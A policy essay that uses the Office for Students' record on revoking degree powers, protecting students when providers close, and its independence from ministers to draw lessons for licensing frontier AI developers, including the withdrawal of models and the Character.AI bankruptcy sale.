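The two reply periods alone take 56 days, and a determined university could add two rounds of litigation. The OfS could avoid the first round by starting with condition B instead, but it would then have to prove how bad the teaching was.

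### The argument over charters in 2016

The University of Bristol's charter establishes a university in the city "from henceforth for ever". Wonkhe quoted this wording in 2016, when the bill that became the 2017 Act appeared, and noted that the university's permanence might now be conditional. It objected that a regulator could undo part of a Royal Charter or an Act of Parliament by order. Universities had ceased to exist before, but only through mergers.

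The objection was partly about drafting. The bill mentioned institutions that had stopped offering higher education as a particular case in which the OfS could revoke a title, but it did not limit the power to them. The author accepted that it was tidy to let the OfS revoke the title of a university that had closed, but the same wording would have let the OfS take the title from Oxford against Oxford's wishes.

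The government argued for equal treatment. In its White Paper, it saw "no compelling reason" to protect incumbents from high-quality competition. If a college founded in 2019 could lose its degree awarding powers for bad teaching, a university founded in 1909 should face the same risk. Students at the old university need protection just as much, and exempting it would give it an advantage that no newcomer could earn.

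That is a good argument for applying the same standard to everyone, but it does not justify giving the decision to a regulator. Parliament could have kept the same standard and required a court ruling or a vote in both Houses before anyone changed a charter.

Parliament kept the power but narrowed it. The bill already gave universities notice, a chance to respond and an appeal. The Act added a closed list of grounds, so the OfS can revoke a title "only if" one of them applies. The tribunal's duty to decide afresh protects universities further, though Wonkhe's article said only that a tribunal might hear an appeal, not how thoroughly. The vague third ground suggests that the critics won only part of what they wanted.

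Nor did equal treatment extend to entry, since the tests that the OfS introduced in August 2025 applied only to new applicants.

### How often the OfS has used these powers

The Office for Students' *Monthly bulletin of regulatory activity* recorded 35 departures from the register until it stopped in January 2025. The table sorts them by the reason given in the bulletin.

| Reason for leaving | Providers |
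|---|---|
| Request to leave, with no merger mentioned | 15 |
| Merger | 14 |
| No longer a higher education provider | 3 |
| Transfer to a new legal body, or division into separately registered colleges | 2 |
| No reason given | 1 |
| Removal for breaking a condition | 0 |

Brit College, which left the register later in 2025, also asked to be removed. A removal under appeal might not appear in the records yet, because the OfS usually publishes removals after the final decision and any appeal, according to its *Amendments to paragraph 72 of the regulatory framework*.

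Some of these exits were less orderly than they look. The OfS removed Applied Business Academy in September 2024 because it was no longer a higher education provider, but by then the removal was a formality. Wonkhe's *Another provider loses access to the loan book* explains that the academy had collapsed after the Department for Education cut off its students' access to loans. An OfS investigation later found unqualified mentors and false or unsuitable teaching placements, and no student received the teaching diploma.

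#### Two revocations

*Degree awarding powers*, a list of Office for Students (OfS) orders up to June 2026, includes one revocation, of the powers held by Spurgeon's College. In 2019 the OfS rejected the college's application to register because its finances were weak, then accepted it a few months later after the college secured a loan. The OfS gave the college degree awarding powers in 2022.

Those powers were due to expire in December 2025. The OfS had paused its assessments, so in July 2025 it extended the powers to November 2028 without an assessment. By the end of August the college was in administration, a form of insolvency. The OfS revoked the powers on 27 April 2026. The college's higher education courses had already closed by then, so the revocation did not protect any students from bad teaching.

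The OfS also revoked an order that had given degree awarding powers to the wrong company. The OfS had meant to authorise LTE Group, which runs a higher education college in Manchester. FE Week's *Limited understanding* reports that the order instead named LTE Group Limited, an online retailer in the same city. The OfS admitted a "drafting error" to a parliamentary committee in August 2025. It revoked *The Power to Award Degrees etc. (LTE Group Limited) Order 2025* (2025) on 29 December, three days before the retailer could have started awarding degrees.

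Neither case involved inherited status. The OfS has varied many powers that the Privy Council granted, but mostly in the holder's favour. For example, it removed the time limits on the University of Law's powers in 2024 and Norland College's in 2025. It barred Warwickshire College from validating other institutions' courses because of doubts about the college's finances, but at the same time gave it permanent powers to award bachelor's degrees.

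The bulletins list no revocation of a university title, and we know of none since. As far as the public record shows, the Office for Students has never used the power disputed in 2016 to take away an old university's title or its right to award degrees.

### What an AI developer would inherit

If Parliament introduced an AI licence, developers would already have models on the market. They would also have agreements, audits and paperwork from other countries, and some would argue that these should count as approval. We drew the comparison with inherited status ourselves.

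| What the developer already has | What it tells the regulator | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A model in public use | How the model has behaved with real customers | Misuse that nobody has noticed or reported |
| A voluntary testing agreement with AISI | What government scientists found | Whether the result was good enough, since AISI sets no legal pass mark |
| An auditor's certificate | That an outsider checked the company's controls | How hard the auditor looked, if the company chose and paid it |
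| Compliance with the EU AI Act | That the developer has tested the model and documented its risks | Whether the model should be on sale, because the EU does not approve models before release |

A Royal Charter gave a university a legal right to award degrees. A developer that released a model before licensing began had no comparable right and was only doing something that no law prohibited. The regulator should accept the developer's existing test results and documents as evidence, which would save time, but make its own decision.

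The regulator would also need to know exactly which version of a model it was licensing. Developers release many versions under similar names, so an official could easily repeat the LTE mistake and approve the wrong one. Each licence should include the model's digital fingerprint as well as its name.

### Continue, reapply or start with a temporary licence

Universities kept their existing degree awarding powers automatically but had to apply to join the new Office for Students (OfS) register. The OfS's *Regulatory Notice 3* (2018) set out temporary rules, which applied until 31 July 2019, for providers whose students could already get loans. This gave the OfS 16 months from the notice's publication to move them to the new system.

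An AI law could choose among three approaches. Suppose 60 frontier models are in use when licensing begins, and the regulator can assess five a month.

Under **automatic continuation**, all 60 models keep running, and the regulator has to find a fault before it can stop one. Customers notice no change. But a model too dangerous to pass the new test could stay on sale for years, and incumbents would have an advantage over newcomers, which would have to pass the test before selling a model.

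Requiring developers to reapply in full for existing models would mean withdrawing each model until it passed. That would treat old and new models equally, but the last model in the queue would be unavailable for a year, even if it was harmless. Hospitals and businesses would lose services because the regulator was short of staff.

A temporary licence would let existing models continue for a fixed period, perhaps 18 months. Developers would have to register within 30 days, report incidents, and let inspectors in from the start. If the regulator assessed the ten riskiest models first, it would finish those in two months. It could leave a chatbot that had shown no dangerous abilities until last.

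The third approach seems best, provided that the licences actually expire. The OfS lists 13 providers whose time-limited degree awarding powers it extended after the 2024–25 pause had prevented or delayed an assessment. Most extensions were for two or three years. The OfS had a decent reason, because letting the powers lapse would have punished students for its own backlog. But Spurgeon's was one of the 13, and its case shows how a temporary permission can remain in force after the facts that justified it have changed.

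An AI regulator should be able to extend a temporary licence once, for perhaps three months, after a short safety check. The EU's grace period for older models is much longer, lasting two years and ending in August 2027. Many of those models will probably be obsolete as products by then, although anyone who downloaded one can still run it.

### A released model that fails

Suppose a developer released a model in March, before licensing began. The developer sold access through its own servers and published the weights, which people downloaded 50,000 times. In September the model received a temporary licence. One condition was that the model must not give beginners substantial help with making a pathogen.

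In November the regulator's testers connect the model, which has not changed since March, to a new scientific search tool. It now gives such help in 30 of 100 attempts. The regulator decides that the developer cannot fix the problem quickly and revokes the licence.

| What the regulator wants | Access through the developer's servers | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Stop new users | The developer closes the service | The developer and hosting sites delete the files, but others can post copies |
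| Stop existing users | They lose access at the same time | Their copies continue to work |
| Repair the model | The developer adds a safeguard for everyone | Each user decides whether to install the new version |
| Detect misuse | The developer checks its logs | The developer has no logs |
| Confirm that the order worked | Officials try to use the service | Nobody can count the remaining copies |

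If 98% of the people who downloaded the weights deleted them, 1,000 would still have a copy, and any of them could make more copies or retrain the model to remove its safeguards. If the risk is a weapon that one person could build, the order would have closed the service but left the main danger in place.

Revocation would still have some value, because it would make it unlawful for British cloud companies, hospitals and banks to run the model, and most of them would obey. It would help much more with faults that harm people through ordinary use, such as giving patients the wrong dose of a medicine, than with danger from criminals, who would ignore the order.

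The regulator could also require the developer to warn users, publish a repaired version and report where the files had spread. It could fine the developer for concealing what it knew about the danger, but should not fine it merely because copies still exist, since the release was lawful in March and nobody can recall them.

Condition C would need different wording for AI because it depends on a change in circumstances. The new search tool would count as one. But if the testers had asked better questions and found that the model had been dangerous all along, only their knowledge would have changed. An AI law should treat new evidence as enough.

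### Property rights and old releases

A developer might argue that revocation takes its property. The European Convention on Human Rights, which British courts apply under the Human Rights Act 1998, protects companies' possessions as well as people's. It also lets a state control the use of property in the public interest, if the burden on owners is proportionate.

Closing a service would normally count as controlling the use of property, because the developer would still own the weights and could study them, repair them or sell access in another country that allowed it. An order to destroy the weights would be much closer to taking the property, and the regulator would need stronger reasons for it, such as evidence that the developer could not prevent the weights from being stolen.

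A developer may have spent £500 million on a model in the reasonable belief that it could sell it for three years. If the regulator shut the model down over a minor fault in the paperwork, a court might find the burden on the developer excessive. A long transition or a narrower order would be fairer. The developer's investment should carry less weight if the model could help someone kill thousands of people.

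The developer might also complain that the rule was retrospective. That would be true if the regulator fined it for releasing the model in March, when no licence existed and the release was lawful. But requiring the service to be safe from September onwards would apply a new rule to a continuing business, as governments do whenever they tighten the safety rules for factories.

Weights that people downloaded before September are harder to fit into this distinction, because the release is over but its effects continue. Parliament could require companies that still run the model to get a licence, because they can choose to stop. It should not immediately criminalise a student for having an old file on a laptop, but it could set a date after which knowingly running the model would be an offence.

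### Should an appeal stop the order?

An appeal delays all three of the OfS's withdrawals. The delay makes sense for a university because a mistaken revocation could drive away staff and applicants before the tribunal corrected it. A few more months of poor teaching would do less damage, and the OfS can suspend a provider's registration immediately if public money is at urgent risk.

For a dangerous model, leaving it in use during an appeal can cost more than withdrawing it. Suppose the developer earns £30 million a month from the model and a successful attack would cost £10 billion. The expected cost of an attack exceeds the lost revenue if the chance of an attack is above 0.3% a month.

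| Monthly chance of an attack | Expected damage in a month | Developer's lost revenue in a month |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | £3 million | £30 million |
| 0.3% | £30 million | £30 million |
| 2% | £200 million | £30 million |

Waiting for the appeal would be reckless if the risk were 2%, but if it were 0.03%, closing the service before the appeal is decided would do more harm than it prevented, unless customers could easily switch to another model. The law cannot simply set a threshold, because nobody will know these probabilities precisely. Still, applying one rule to every appeal would probably be a mistake.

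Appeals about a developer's finances or management should normally suspend the regulator's order, as they do for universities. If the regulator has evidence that a model could soon cause deaths or very large damage, the order should take effect at once. A judge should review it within about three days. It should lapse after 45 days, as a provisional order would under the FRONTIER Act, unless the regulator has proved its case at a full hearing.

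The judge should also be able to narrow the order. In the example, the developer might keep the service open but block biology questions and the search tool during the appeal. That would protect most of its revenue if the block worked, which testers could check before the judge agreed.

An immediate order will sometimes be wrong. Six months offline would cost this developer £180 million, and a smaller company might not survive it. Parliament could require compensation when the regulator had ignored evidence or acted in bad faith, but not every time it lost a legal challenge. If officials expected a bill of £180 million for an honest mistake, they might wait until they were certain, which could be only after an attack.

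### A threat that no large incumbent has seen carried out

Universities may meet their conditions partly because they know that the OfS could end their power to award degrees, in which case the lack of revocations would be a sign of success. But the record would look the same if no vice-chancellor believed that the OfS would ever use this sanction. How the OfS handles less drastic measures gives some indication of which explanation is closer to the truth.

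The OfS has rarely used its milder formal penalties. Up to January 2025, its bulletins list two fines, £37,231 for the University of Buckingham and £1,000 for a small film school, and no suspensions. It relied mainly on specific conditions, imposing them on five universities over student outcomes in July 2024 alone. One of the two legal routes to removing a provider for a breach requires an earlier fine or suspension, and a specific condition does not meet that requirement.

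Even a finding of poor quality can take years and have mild consequences. In May 2022 the OfS began examining courses at RTC Education, which trades as Regent College London. Kernohan's *Enhanced monitoring at RTC, condition of registration at Greater Manchester* reports that the OfS published its decision 45 months later, in February 2026. The OfS found that RTC had broken three conditions on quality and standards.

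The Office for Students' *RTC Education Ltd and University of Greater Manchester* (2026) explains that RTC's penalty was enhanced monitoring, which means sending the regulator extra information. The regulator imposed a new registration condition on the University of Greater Manchester. These responses may have been proportionate, but they would not make another university fear losing its charter.

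The threat of removal from the register is weakest against providers that are already leaving. Ratcliffe, in *You're not on the list*, pointed out that removal means little to a college that is giving up higher education and entering administration. In theory, the threat is strongest against a large, healthy university, but such a university knows that the OfS would have to consider the disruption to tens of thousands of students.

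A large AI developer could make the same calculation. Suppose it earns £2 billion a year in Britain and thinks there is a 1% chance that the regulator would close all its services for a year. Its expected loss is £20 million. If it thinks there is a 50% chance of a 30-day suspension, which would cost about £164 million, its expected loss is £82 million. The smaller penalty deters it about four times as much because the developer thinks the regulator is far more likely to use it.

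An AI regulator should therefore have several steps between a fine and full revocation, and use them early. Besides limiting a developer's growth, it could switch off one dangerous feature, or withdraw one model while the others continued. A developer that had already lost one model for a month would more readily believe that it could lose its licence. The regulator should publish in advance which failures lead to which step, and apply the same steps to companies of every size.

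## What happens to users when a licence is withdrawn

A student at a badly run college can usually still finish a degree. If the OfS cuts off the college's public money to protect that student, the college may run out of cash, and the student may leave with debts and no qualification. No other university has to accept someone halfway through a course.

Students can fare badly even when they transfer successfully. In September 2026 the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), which handles student complaints, and the university consultancy SUMS published interviews with students affected by closures. According to Times Higher Education's *Closures ‘led to divorce, homelessness and visa revocation’*, many of those who transferred had little contact with their new university, and some visited it only once, for their graduation.

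### Plans and directions

Under condition C3, a provider has a student protection plan, which sets out the risks to its students' courses and what it would do about them. When providers got into trouble, however, the Office for Students found that the plan was only a "starting point for discussion" and that events could move too quickly for its existing tools.

The Office for Students (OfS) added condition C4 in April 2021. If there is a material risk that a provider will stop teaching higher education, the OfS can issue a student protection direction, which tells the provider what to do for its students and by when. The OfS's *Regulatory notice 6* (2021) gives a shortage of cash over the next 12 months as the main example. A college with £2 million in the bank that expects to receive £7 million and spend £10 million would be £1 million short. If it hoped to cover the gap by selling a building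 but had no buyer, the OfS could treat the sale as uncertain and issue a direction.

A direction can require any of the following measures. The right-hand column is our own assessment.

| Measure | What the student gets | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Teach-out | The chance to finish the degree, or at least the current year or term | The college can't pay its lecturers |
| Transfer | A place at another provider | The nearest similar course is 100 miles away or covers different material |
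| Exit award | A formal record of work completed so far | Employers may not value part of a degree |
| Refunds and compensation | Fees, living costs and other losses | The college has no money left |
| Archiving | Access to marks and certificates in later years | The college closes before anyone copies the records |

The OfS can also make the provider write all this up as a "market exit plan". It decides case by case whether the plan should be public. Publication helps applicants, who could otherwise enrol at a college that is about to close. But one governor told Advance HE that an institution is "bound to fail" once people learn of a direction, because students, staff and suppliers lose confidence in it.

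In 2026 the OfS proposed to scrap student protection plans and rely on C4 and a new condition, C6 (the Office for Students' *Remove requirements relating to student protection plans*). Wonkhe's *Ministers are throwing students to the wolves* objects that the plans are the only published statement of the risks students face. Dropping a document that nobody could use in a crisis is reasonable, but C4 applies only once closure is a real possibility, so applicants would have less warning before then.

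### What the OfS cannot do

Susan Lapworth, then chief executive of the OfS, told MPs in November 2025 that the regulator had neither the powers nor the funding to stop an institution from failing. It cannot appoint an administrator, but it can direct a provider to consult an insolvency expert. Since 2017, further education colleges, which mostly teach below degree level, have had a special administration regime meant to let students finish in an orderly way, whereas universities have nothing similar.

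Lapworth also admitted that directions lose their force as a provider nears collapse, because its managers worry less about later action by the regulator (House of Commons Education Committee, *Higher Education and Funding*, 2025). Fining an insolvent college would leave even less money for its students. The OfS thought its tools worked reasonably well for small, cooperative providers, but it thought it was "unlikely" to secure reasonable outcomes if a large university with many faculties closed.

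What happens next may depend on the provider's legal form. A college that is an ordinary company may be able to enter administration and keep teaching for a while. Beyond the Vote (2025), a site that summarises parliamentary documents, reports that lawyers and others told the committee a university with a Royal Charter would go straight into liquidation and have to stop teaching. Ministers disagree and say a liquidator could carry on the university's business. They cite Thomas Cook, the failed travel company, but Wonkhe notes that its customers needed about a fortnight to fly home, while a degree takes three years.

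In May 2026 the committee asked for a special administration regime and an early warning protocol. The government rejected the regime in July, arguing that it would be complex, could make lenders nervous, and would not guarantee that important courses survived (Beyond the Vote's *3rd Special Report* (2026)). The government left early warnings to the OfS.

### GSM London

GSM London was a private college that taught degrees validated by the University of Plymouth. It grew quickly after ministers let private colleges recruit unlimited numbers of students with public loans. At its peak it had almost 6,000 of these students, more than Imperial College and the London School of Economics combined, according to Times Higher Education's *GSM exit rounds off failed era of for-profit HE expansion*. It received £152 million of public money in the six years to 2017–18.

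There were plenty of warning signs. Expansion on this scale is hard to manage, teaching quality and drop-out rates caused concern at some of the colleges that grew this way, and the government later brought back limits on their student numbers. GSM had shrunk to 3,500 students when it went into administration in the summer of 2019. It said it could not "recruit and retain" enough students to cover its costs, and that teaching would end in September.

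Because GSM had not yet joined the OfS register, it had no approved student protection plan. Plymouth's plan mentioned students at the colleges whose courses it validated, and a task force that included the OIA tried to help GSM's students. But some had started at unusual times of year or were on accelerated two-year degrees. The OIA's *Closure of GSM London* explains that these students had not reached the end of a stage when the college failed, which made it harder to fit them into another university's timetable.

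The OIA recommended £6,500 for one student who complained and £4,582 for another, when a year on a three-year GSM course cost about £6,250. It warned that both students would probably get much less, because students were unsecured creditors, who are paid only after those with stronger claims (Times Higher Education's *GSM exit ‘shows need for insurance plan’ for stranded students*).

Condition C4 now lets the OfS start planning before a provider runs out of money, although it would not have bound an unregistered college like GSM. Students still have no compensation fund like the ATOL scheme, which pays package holiday customers when a travel company fails.

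### Closures since 2019, and providers in deficit

The Academy of Live and Recorded Arts (ALRA), a drama school, closed even more abruptly. Students found the building locked on the morning it went into liquidation in 2022. The government helped them transfer. As of July 2026, the latest failures were Spurgeon's College, described above, and the Dartington Hall Trust, which ran Schumacher College in Devon. One MP told the Education Committee that some of Schumacher's international students had given up jobs and homes, and learned only on arriving in Britain that their course would not run. Wonkhe points out that nobody has published an evaluation of what happened to the students in either case.

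These were small institutions. When the much larger University of Dundee ran into serious difficulty, the Scottish government gave it financial aid. The OfS does not regulate Scottish universities, and the skills minister, Jacqui Smith, would not promise similar aid for an English one. She said ministers would act to protect students, research and taxpayers, not solely to save a provider.

The OfS has changed a good deal since the Lords committee and David Behan urged it to pay more attention to universities' finances. It now publishes two financial updates a year, sends experts into some struggling providers, and makes earlier contact with universities that might take their students.

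Universities' finances have not recovered. The Office for Students' *OfS warns against persistent over-optimism* reports that 35.8% of institutions had a deficit in 2024–25 and that 42.7% forecast one for 2025–26. In December 2026 the regulator warned that universities would receive £1.4 billion less than expected this year. This Day's *UK Varsities Face £1.4bn Funding Shortfall As Foreign Student Enrolment Falls* (2026) reports that it had "acute" concerns about 15 institutions and "actual" concerns about another 58. A year earlier Lapworth had counted 24 at risk of closing within 12 months and about 26 at risk within two or three years. If the categories are the same, the group at most immediate risk has shrunk, but the next group has more than doubled.

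Higher education providers forecast a 2.5% rise in international postgraduates, but the number of confirmations they issued, which students need for a visa, fell by 18.9% (Wonkhe, *OfS sees risks to sector financial stability*, 2026). A regulator that relies on a company's own forecasts may therefore start planning for the company's closure too late.

A provider can also survive by giving students less. In a survey for the OfS, 52% of students had noticed cost-cutting, and 83% of those (about 43% of all respondents) said it had changed the experience they were promised. A course closure isn't a reportable event, according to Wonkhe's *Are financial sustainability and student protection compatible?* (2026). An AI developer in trouble could similarly switch customers to a cheaper model without telling them, or cut the team that watches for misuse.

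### Who depends on a frontier model

The comparison with AI from here on is our own, apart from the facts about Character.AI. A university knows who its students are, but a developer may not know who depends on its model, because a hospital, for example, may buy software from a company that rents the model from a cloud provider. The switching times below are rough guesses.

| User | Example | Effect of a sudden shutdown | Time to switch |
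|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer | Someone who uses a chatbot to plan meals and draft letters | Inconvenience and lost chat history, or real distress if the chatbot was a companion | Minutes, though a companion may be irreplaceable |
| Business | A software firm whose product sends every query to the model | The product stops working | Days or weeks, to adapt and retest it |
| Public service | A council that summarises social workers' notes | A backlog of cases | Months, if it has to run a new procurement |
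| Safety-critical user | A hospital that uses the model to pick out urgent scans | Doctors may see the most urgent patients too late | Months, unless staff can take over by hand |

Most users in the first two rows could use another model. The regulator should therefore devote most of its planning to users in the last two rows, who are far fewer but could suffer much greater harm.

### Ways to withdraw a model

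An AI regulator would have several options besides switching everything off at once.

| Method | When it works well | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on new customers | The fault matters more as use grows | An existing customer can already cause a disaster |
| Staged withdrawal | The danger is moderate and some users need time | The model could cause mass harm next week |
| Return to an earlier model | An update introduced the fault | The old model has the same fault, or the developer has deleted it |
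| Transfer to another operator | The model is sound but the developer is dishonest or insolvent | The model itself is dangerous |

Suppose the regulator finds that a developer has repeatedly lied about its security. There is no sign that the model is dangerous in ordinary use, but thieves might be able to steal it. The regulator could ban new customers immediately and send its own security staff to watch over the weights. Consumers might have 30 days to download their data, and businesses 90 days to move to another supplier. If 120 hospitals used the model and a replacement supplier could move ten a week, the hospitals would need 12 weeks. A deadline of 120 days would leave them about five more weeks to deal with problems.

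If the same model reliably helped beginners build a biological weapon, a 120-day withdrawal would be indefensible. The developer would have to cut off the public at once, but might still be able to serve hospitals through a restricted version that accepted only scans.

A company that built its product around a model whose licence is withdrawn may find that an earlier model can't do the job. The earlier model may also lack recent security fixes. The regulator should approve the fallback model in advance and test it again before ordering anyone to use it.

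### The Character.AI bankruptcy

Character.AI let people talk to chatbots that played characters, including therapists and romantic partners. It failed after heavy computing costs and lawsuits over harm to young users, some of whom had died. It was not a frontier developer, and no regulator withdrew a licence from it, but a developer that lost its licence would also lose its income and could soon fail too.

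Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, under a procedure that lets a business keep running while it deals with its debts. The Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcies asked the court to appoint a privacy ombudsman to advise on the sale of user data. The judge encouraged the company to consider one but did not require it, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026).

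On 14 November Character.AI chose an opening bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, which had existed for one day and offered $10 million. Character.AI tried to keep the bidder's backer secret, but the judge insisted on disclosure and it named Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm (Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*). Smirks and Pangs won the auction in early December, bidding more than $32 million for the brand, website, apps and AI models. Disney agreed to pay $20 million for certain legal claims and a licence to some of Character.AI's intellectual property.

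Adult users should see little disruption. The company says in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that they will keep their accounts, characters and chat histories. It will not transfer the accounts or data of users under 18, and did not explain in the announcement what would happen to their chats. The court still had to approve the sale at a hearing set for 7 and 8 December, and the company hoped to complete it around the end of the month.

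Forty-two state attorneys general opposed the sale of Character.AI users' chats, arguing that the company had promised never to sell them (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*). They estimated that the data covered more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of which belonged to minors. Character.AI replied that its privacy policy allowed the transfer and that the buyer was acquiring a working service rather than just data.

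A user who wants to keep talking to the same character needs the new owner to have the old chats, but may never have agreed to share them with that owner. Few students would object if a new university received their exam marks, but people told these chatbots things they might not tell a friend. The new owner should get a user's history only if the user agrees, and the old company should delete the rest after a fixed period.

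Bryan Jones wanted the court to pause the sale of the models as well, until it knew how the company had built them and whether the company had any right to the data it used (Jones 2026, *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*). But the court also had reason to hurry, because the assets lose value during a delay.

An AI regulator would face the same pressure. The sale was due to be completed only 47 days after the choice of Smirks and Pangs. A regulator that took 90 days to assess a licence application would still have been checking the buyer in February. The law should say that a licence does not pass to whoever buys the model, and that a buyer without one may only keep the service running for existing users, under supervision. Otherwise a developer that failed the regulator's tests could sell its model to a company the regulator had not tested.

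### When a developer is too widely used to close

Seven of the 24 providers that most worried the OfS in November 2025 had more than 3,000 students. The OfS knew it probably could not protect students if a very large university closed, which gives it a strong reason to keep even a bad one open.

The same problem could be worse in AI because a few companies serve most of the market. Suppose every developer has enough computing power to serve 20% more users. If the regulator closed a developer with 10% of the market, its rivals could take on another 18% of the market, which is more than enough. If it closed one with 60%, they could take on only 8%, or about one in seven of the displaced users. Under these assumptions, the regulator could close a developer without causing a shortage only if that developer had less than about 17% of the market.

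Rivals could rent the closed company's data centres, but moving the work would take time. Meanwhile, ministers would hear from hospitals, banks and millions of angry customers. They would not hear from the people the model might have harmed, because those people would not know they had been at risk. A regulator in this position might repeatedly accept weak promises from the largest developer while closing a small one for the same breach.

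Stricter exit duties for developers with larger market shares would reduce this pressure. The regulator could also limit how many hospitals or power companies rely on one model without a tested alternative. Small, early sanctions would help too, since the regulator could switch off a single feature for a week without other developers having to take on every user in the market.

### Duties to settle before granting a licence

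A developer that wants a licence has every reason to prepare for its own failure if the regulator requires it. Once it is insolvent, its managers may have left and its creditors will want the money, so the regulator would face the same problem as the OfS. An AI law should therefore make the following duties part of the entry test:

- The developer keeps an up-to-date list of public services and safety-critical users, including those that reach its model through another company.
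- It sets aside money in a trust that its creditors cannot touch. If serving the critical users costs £4 million a month and they need six months to move, the trust should hold £24 million.
- It names a standby operator, which the regulator checks in advance. The standby operator receives the weights only if the regulator orders a transfer, so that there isn't a second copy for thieves to target.
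- It keeps the last approved version of each model ready to run for at least a year.
- It tells users, before they sign up, what will happen to their data if the company closes or changes hands, and lets them download it in a form that other services can read.

The regulator should test these arrangements, because the OfS approved student protection plans that turned out not to be ready. Once a year, the developer could move a few volunteer customers to the fallback model for a day. If a hospital's software failed with the fallback model, its staff would find out while the main model was still available.

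A hospital that uses a model to sort scans also needs doctors who can sort them without it. An AI licence would bind the developer but not the hospital, so the health service would have to require hospitals to keep such doctors, preferably before they signed a contract for the model. If the developer is foreign, a British court may struggle to control its bankruptcy in, for example, Delaware, so the trust should hold its money in Britain and the standby operator should have computers there.

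## Independence from ministers and from the regulated

If an AI regulator wanted to close a large developer, ministers who hoped the company would build data centres in Britain might object. The company would object too, and it might be paying a large share of the regulator's budget. The Office for Students (OfS) faces milder versions of both pressures, because ministers choose its leaders and the universities and colleges it regulates pay most of its running costs.

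### How ministers can influence the OfS

Under the 2017 Act the OfS is not a "servant or agent of the Crown", and it makes its own decisions about individual providers. Ministers can still influence it in five ways, which the OfS listed for the House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee. The numbers in the table come from David Behan's *Independent Review of the Office for Students*.

| Ministers' power | What it requires of the OfS | How ministers had used it by mid-2024 |
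|---|---|---|
| Appointments | To work under the leaders they choose | They appoint the board, the chief executive and two other directors |
| Guidance | To consider it, though not necessarily to follow it | 27 letters |
| General directions, made through regulations | To comply | Never |
| Conditions on grant money | To distribute the money as they specify | Three times |
| Demands for information | To supply it | Officials also review the OfS's performance every quarter |

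The Act limits these powers to protect academic freedom. Guidance, grant conditions and directions may refer to a particular course, but not to its content or how lecturers teach and assess it. They may not deal with how a university chooses students or hires and dismisses academics, or lead the OfS to make a university start or stop a particular course. For example, ministers can offer money for more medical places but cannot tell the OfS what medical students should learn.

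These limits protect universities better than they protect the regulator. In March 2022 the education secretary asked the OfS to put its approach to sexual harassment into a registration condition "as soon as possible". By contrast, the government gives Ofwat, the water regulator, only high-level aims and leaves it to decide whether to change companies' licences.

### Two inquiries with different answers

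In 2023 most of the Lords committee's witnesses thought the OfS was too close to ministers. According to the University of Huddersfield, after some MPs and newspapers complained about students' written English, the OfS told universities to assess spelling and grammar without first finding out what they already did. Former members of the OfS's student panel said that, after they raised inclusive curricula, a senior representative hinted that the panel's future might come under review. The committee concluded that the OfS had too often turned the views of ministers and the media into demands on providers.

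The OfS did sometimes resist ministers. It kept the National Student Survey when they wanted to scrap it, and it disagreed with them about removing extra funding for London universities. Michael Barber, its first chair, said it had fought hard over the survey, "but always behind the scenes". Arguing in private may have been the best way to win, but it meant that universities rarely saw the OfS disagree with the government.

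A year later, Behan found no evidence that ministers or officials had unduly influenced the regulator's operational decisions. Of the 27 letters, 22 were about grants, and ministers have to send such letters to a body that distributes their money. Eleven of the 27 arrived during the pandemic. But in Behan's survey, 68% of providers disagreed that the OfS was independent of government.

The two inquiries' conclusions can both be right because they mostly asked different questions. The Lords asked who set the OfS's priorities, while Behan looked for interference in its decisions. If a public letter has already persuaded the OfS to investigate a type of course, a minister has no need to contact an investigator about one university.

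Each inquiry's evidence also had a weakness. Many of the committee's witnesses came from universities, which had an interest in presenting unwelcome rules as political. Behan relied partly on interviews with civil servants and OfS leaders, who would have had little reason to volunteer that anyone had made an improper request.

The Lords wanted ministers to send less prescriptive guidance. Behan asked the OfS to explain its reasons more openly and the Department for Education to route new requests through the team that oversees the regulator. Bishop called the government's response to the Lords "underwhelming" in *The Office for Students needs support to assert its independence*, published by the Institute for Government, a think tank.

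### Who leads the regulator

Much of the argument concerned James Wharton, a former Conservative MP who chaired the OfS while taking the Conservative whip in the House of Lords, which means sitting and normally voting with the party then in government. The rules allowed this, and Wharton told the committee that party membership had never influenced a decision. But the committee listed six peers who had given up the governing party's whip to chair a regulator, including Michael Grade at Ofcom. It thought that serving politicians who chair regulators should always give up the whip. Bishop and Gill of the Institute for Government reported that the government declined to make this a requirement.

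Behan pointed out that Sally Morgan had kept the Labour whip while chairing Ofsted, the schools inspectorate, without making Ofsted seem less effective. But Labour was in opposition at the time, so her case is weak evidence about a chair who belongs to the governing party. Behan also cited Dido Harding, who is a closer comparison because she kept the Conservative whip as chair of NHS Improvement under a Conservative government.

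Wharton resigned in July 2024, soon after Labour won the general election. Later that month the government published Behan's review and, the same day, made him interim chair at £29,500 a year for one day a week (Mellor, in *OfS independent reviewer becomes regulator’s chair*).

Behan's appointment was badly timed, because his review had just dismissed many doubts about independence as "perceptions only". Nothing suggests that he shaped the findings to get the job. A Conservative government had commissioned the review and a Labour one appointed him, so a harsher verdict on past interference would have done little to embarrass the new ministers. He had also run the Care Quality Commission, which regulates health and social care. But readers had to take his independence as a reviewer on trust, which ministers could have avoided by appointing someone else for a few months.

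On the same day, ministers halted new free speech powers that the OfS was due to start using the following week. They could change the regulator's work substantially without issuing a direction.

The current chair, Edward Peck, used to run Nottingham Trent University (Times Higher Education, *Who will be the next leader of the Office for Students?*, 2025). Susan Lapworth left as chief executive at Easter 2026, a few months before her term ended, and the OfS gave no reason (Chowen, *Office for Students chief to leave at Easter*). The education secretary chose Ruth Hannant and Polly Payne to share the post from 15 June (Office for Students, *Ruth Hannant and Polly Payne appointed as OfS chief executives*, 2026). Both are senior civil servants and former directors at the Department for Education (Times Higher Education, *Ruth Hannant and Polly Payne to co-lead Office for Students*, 2026).

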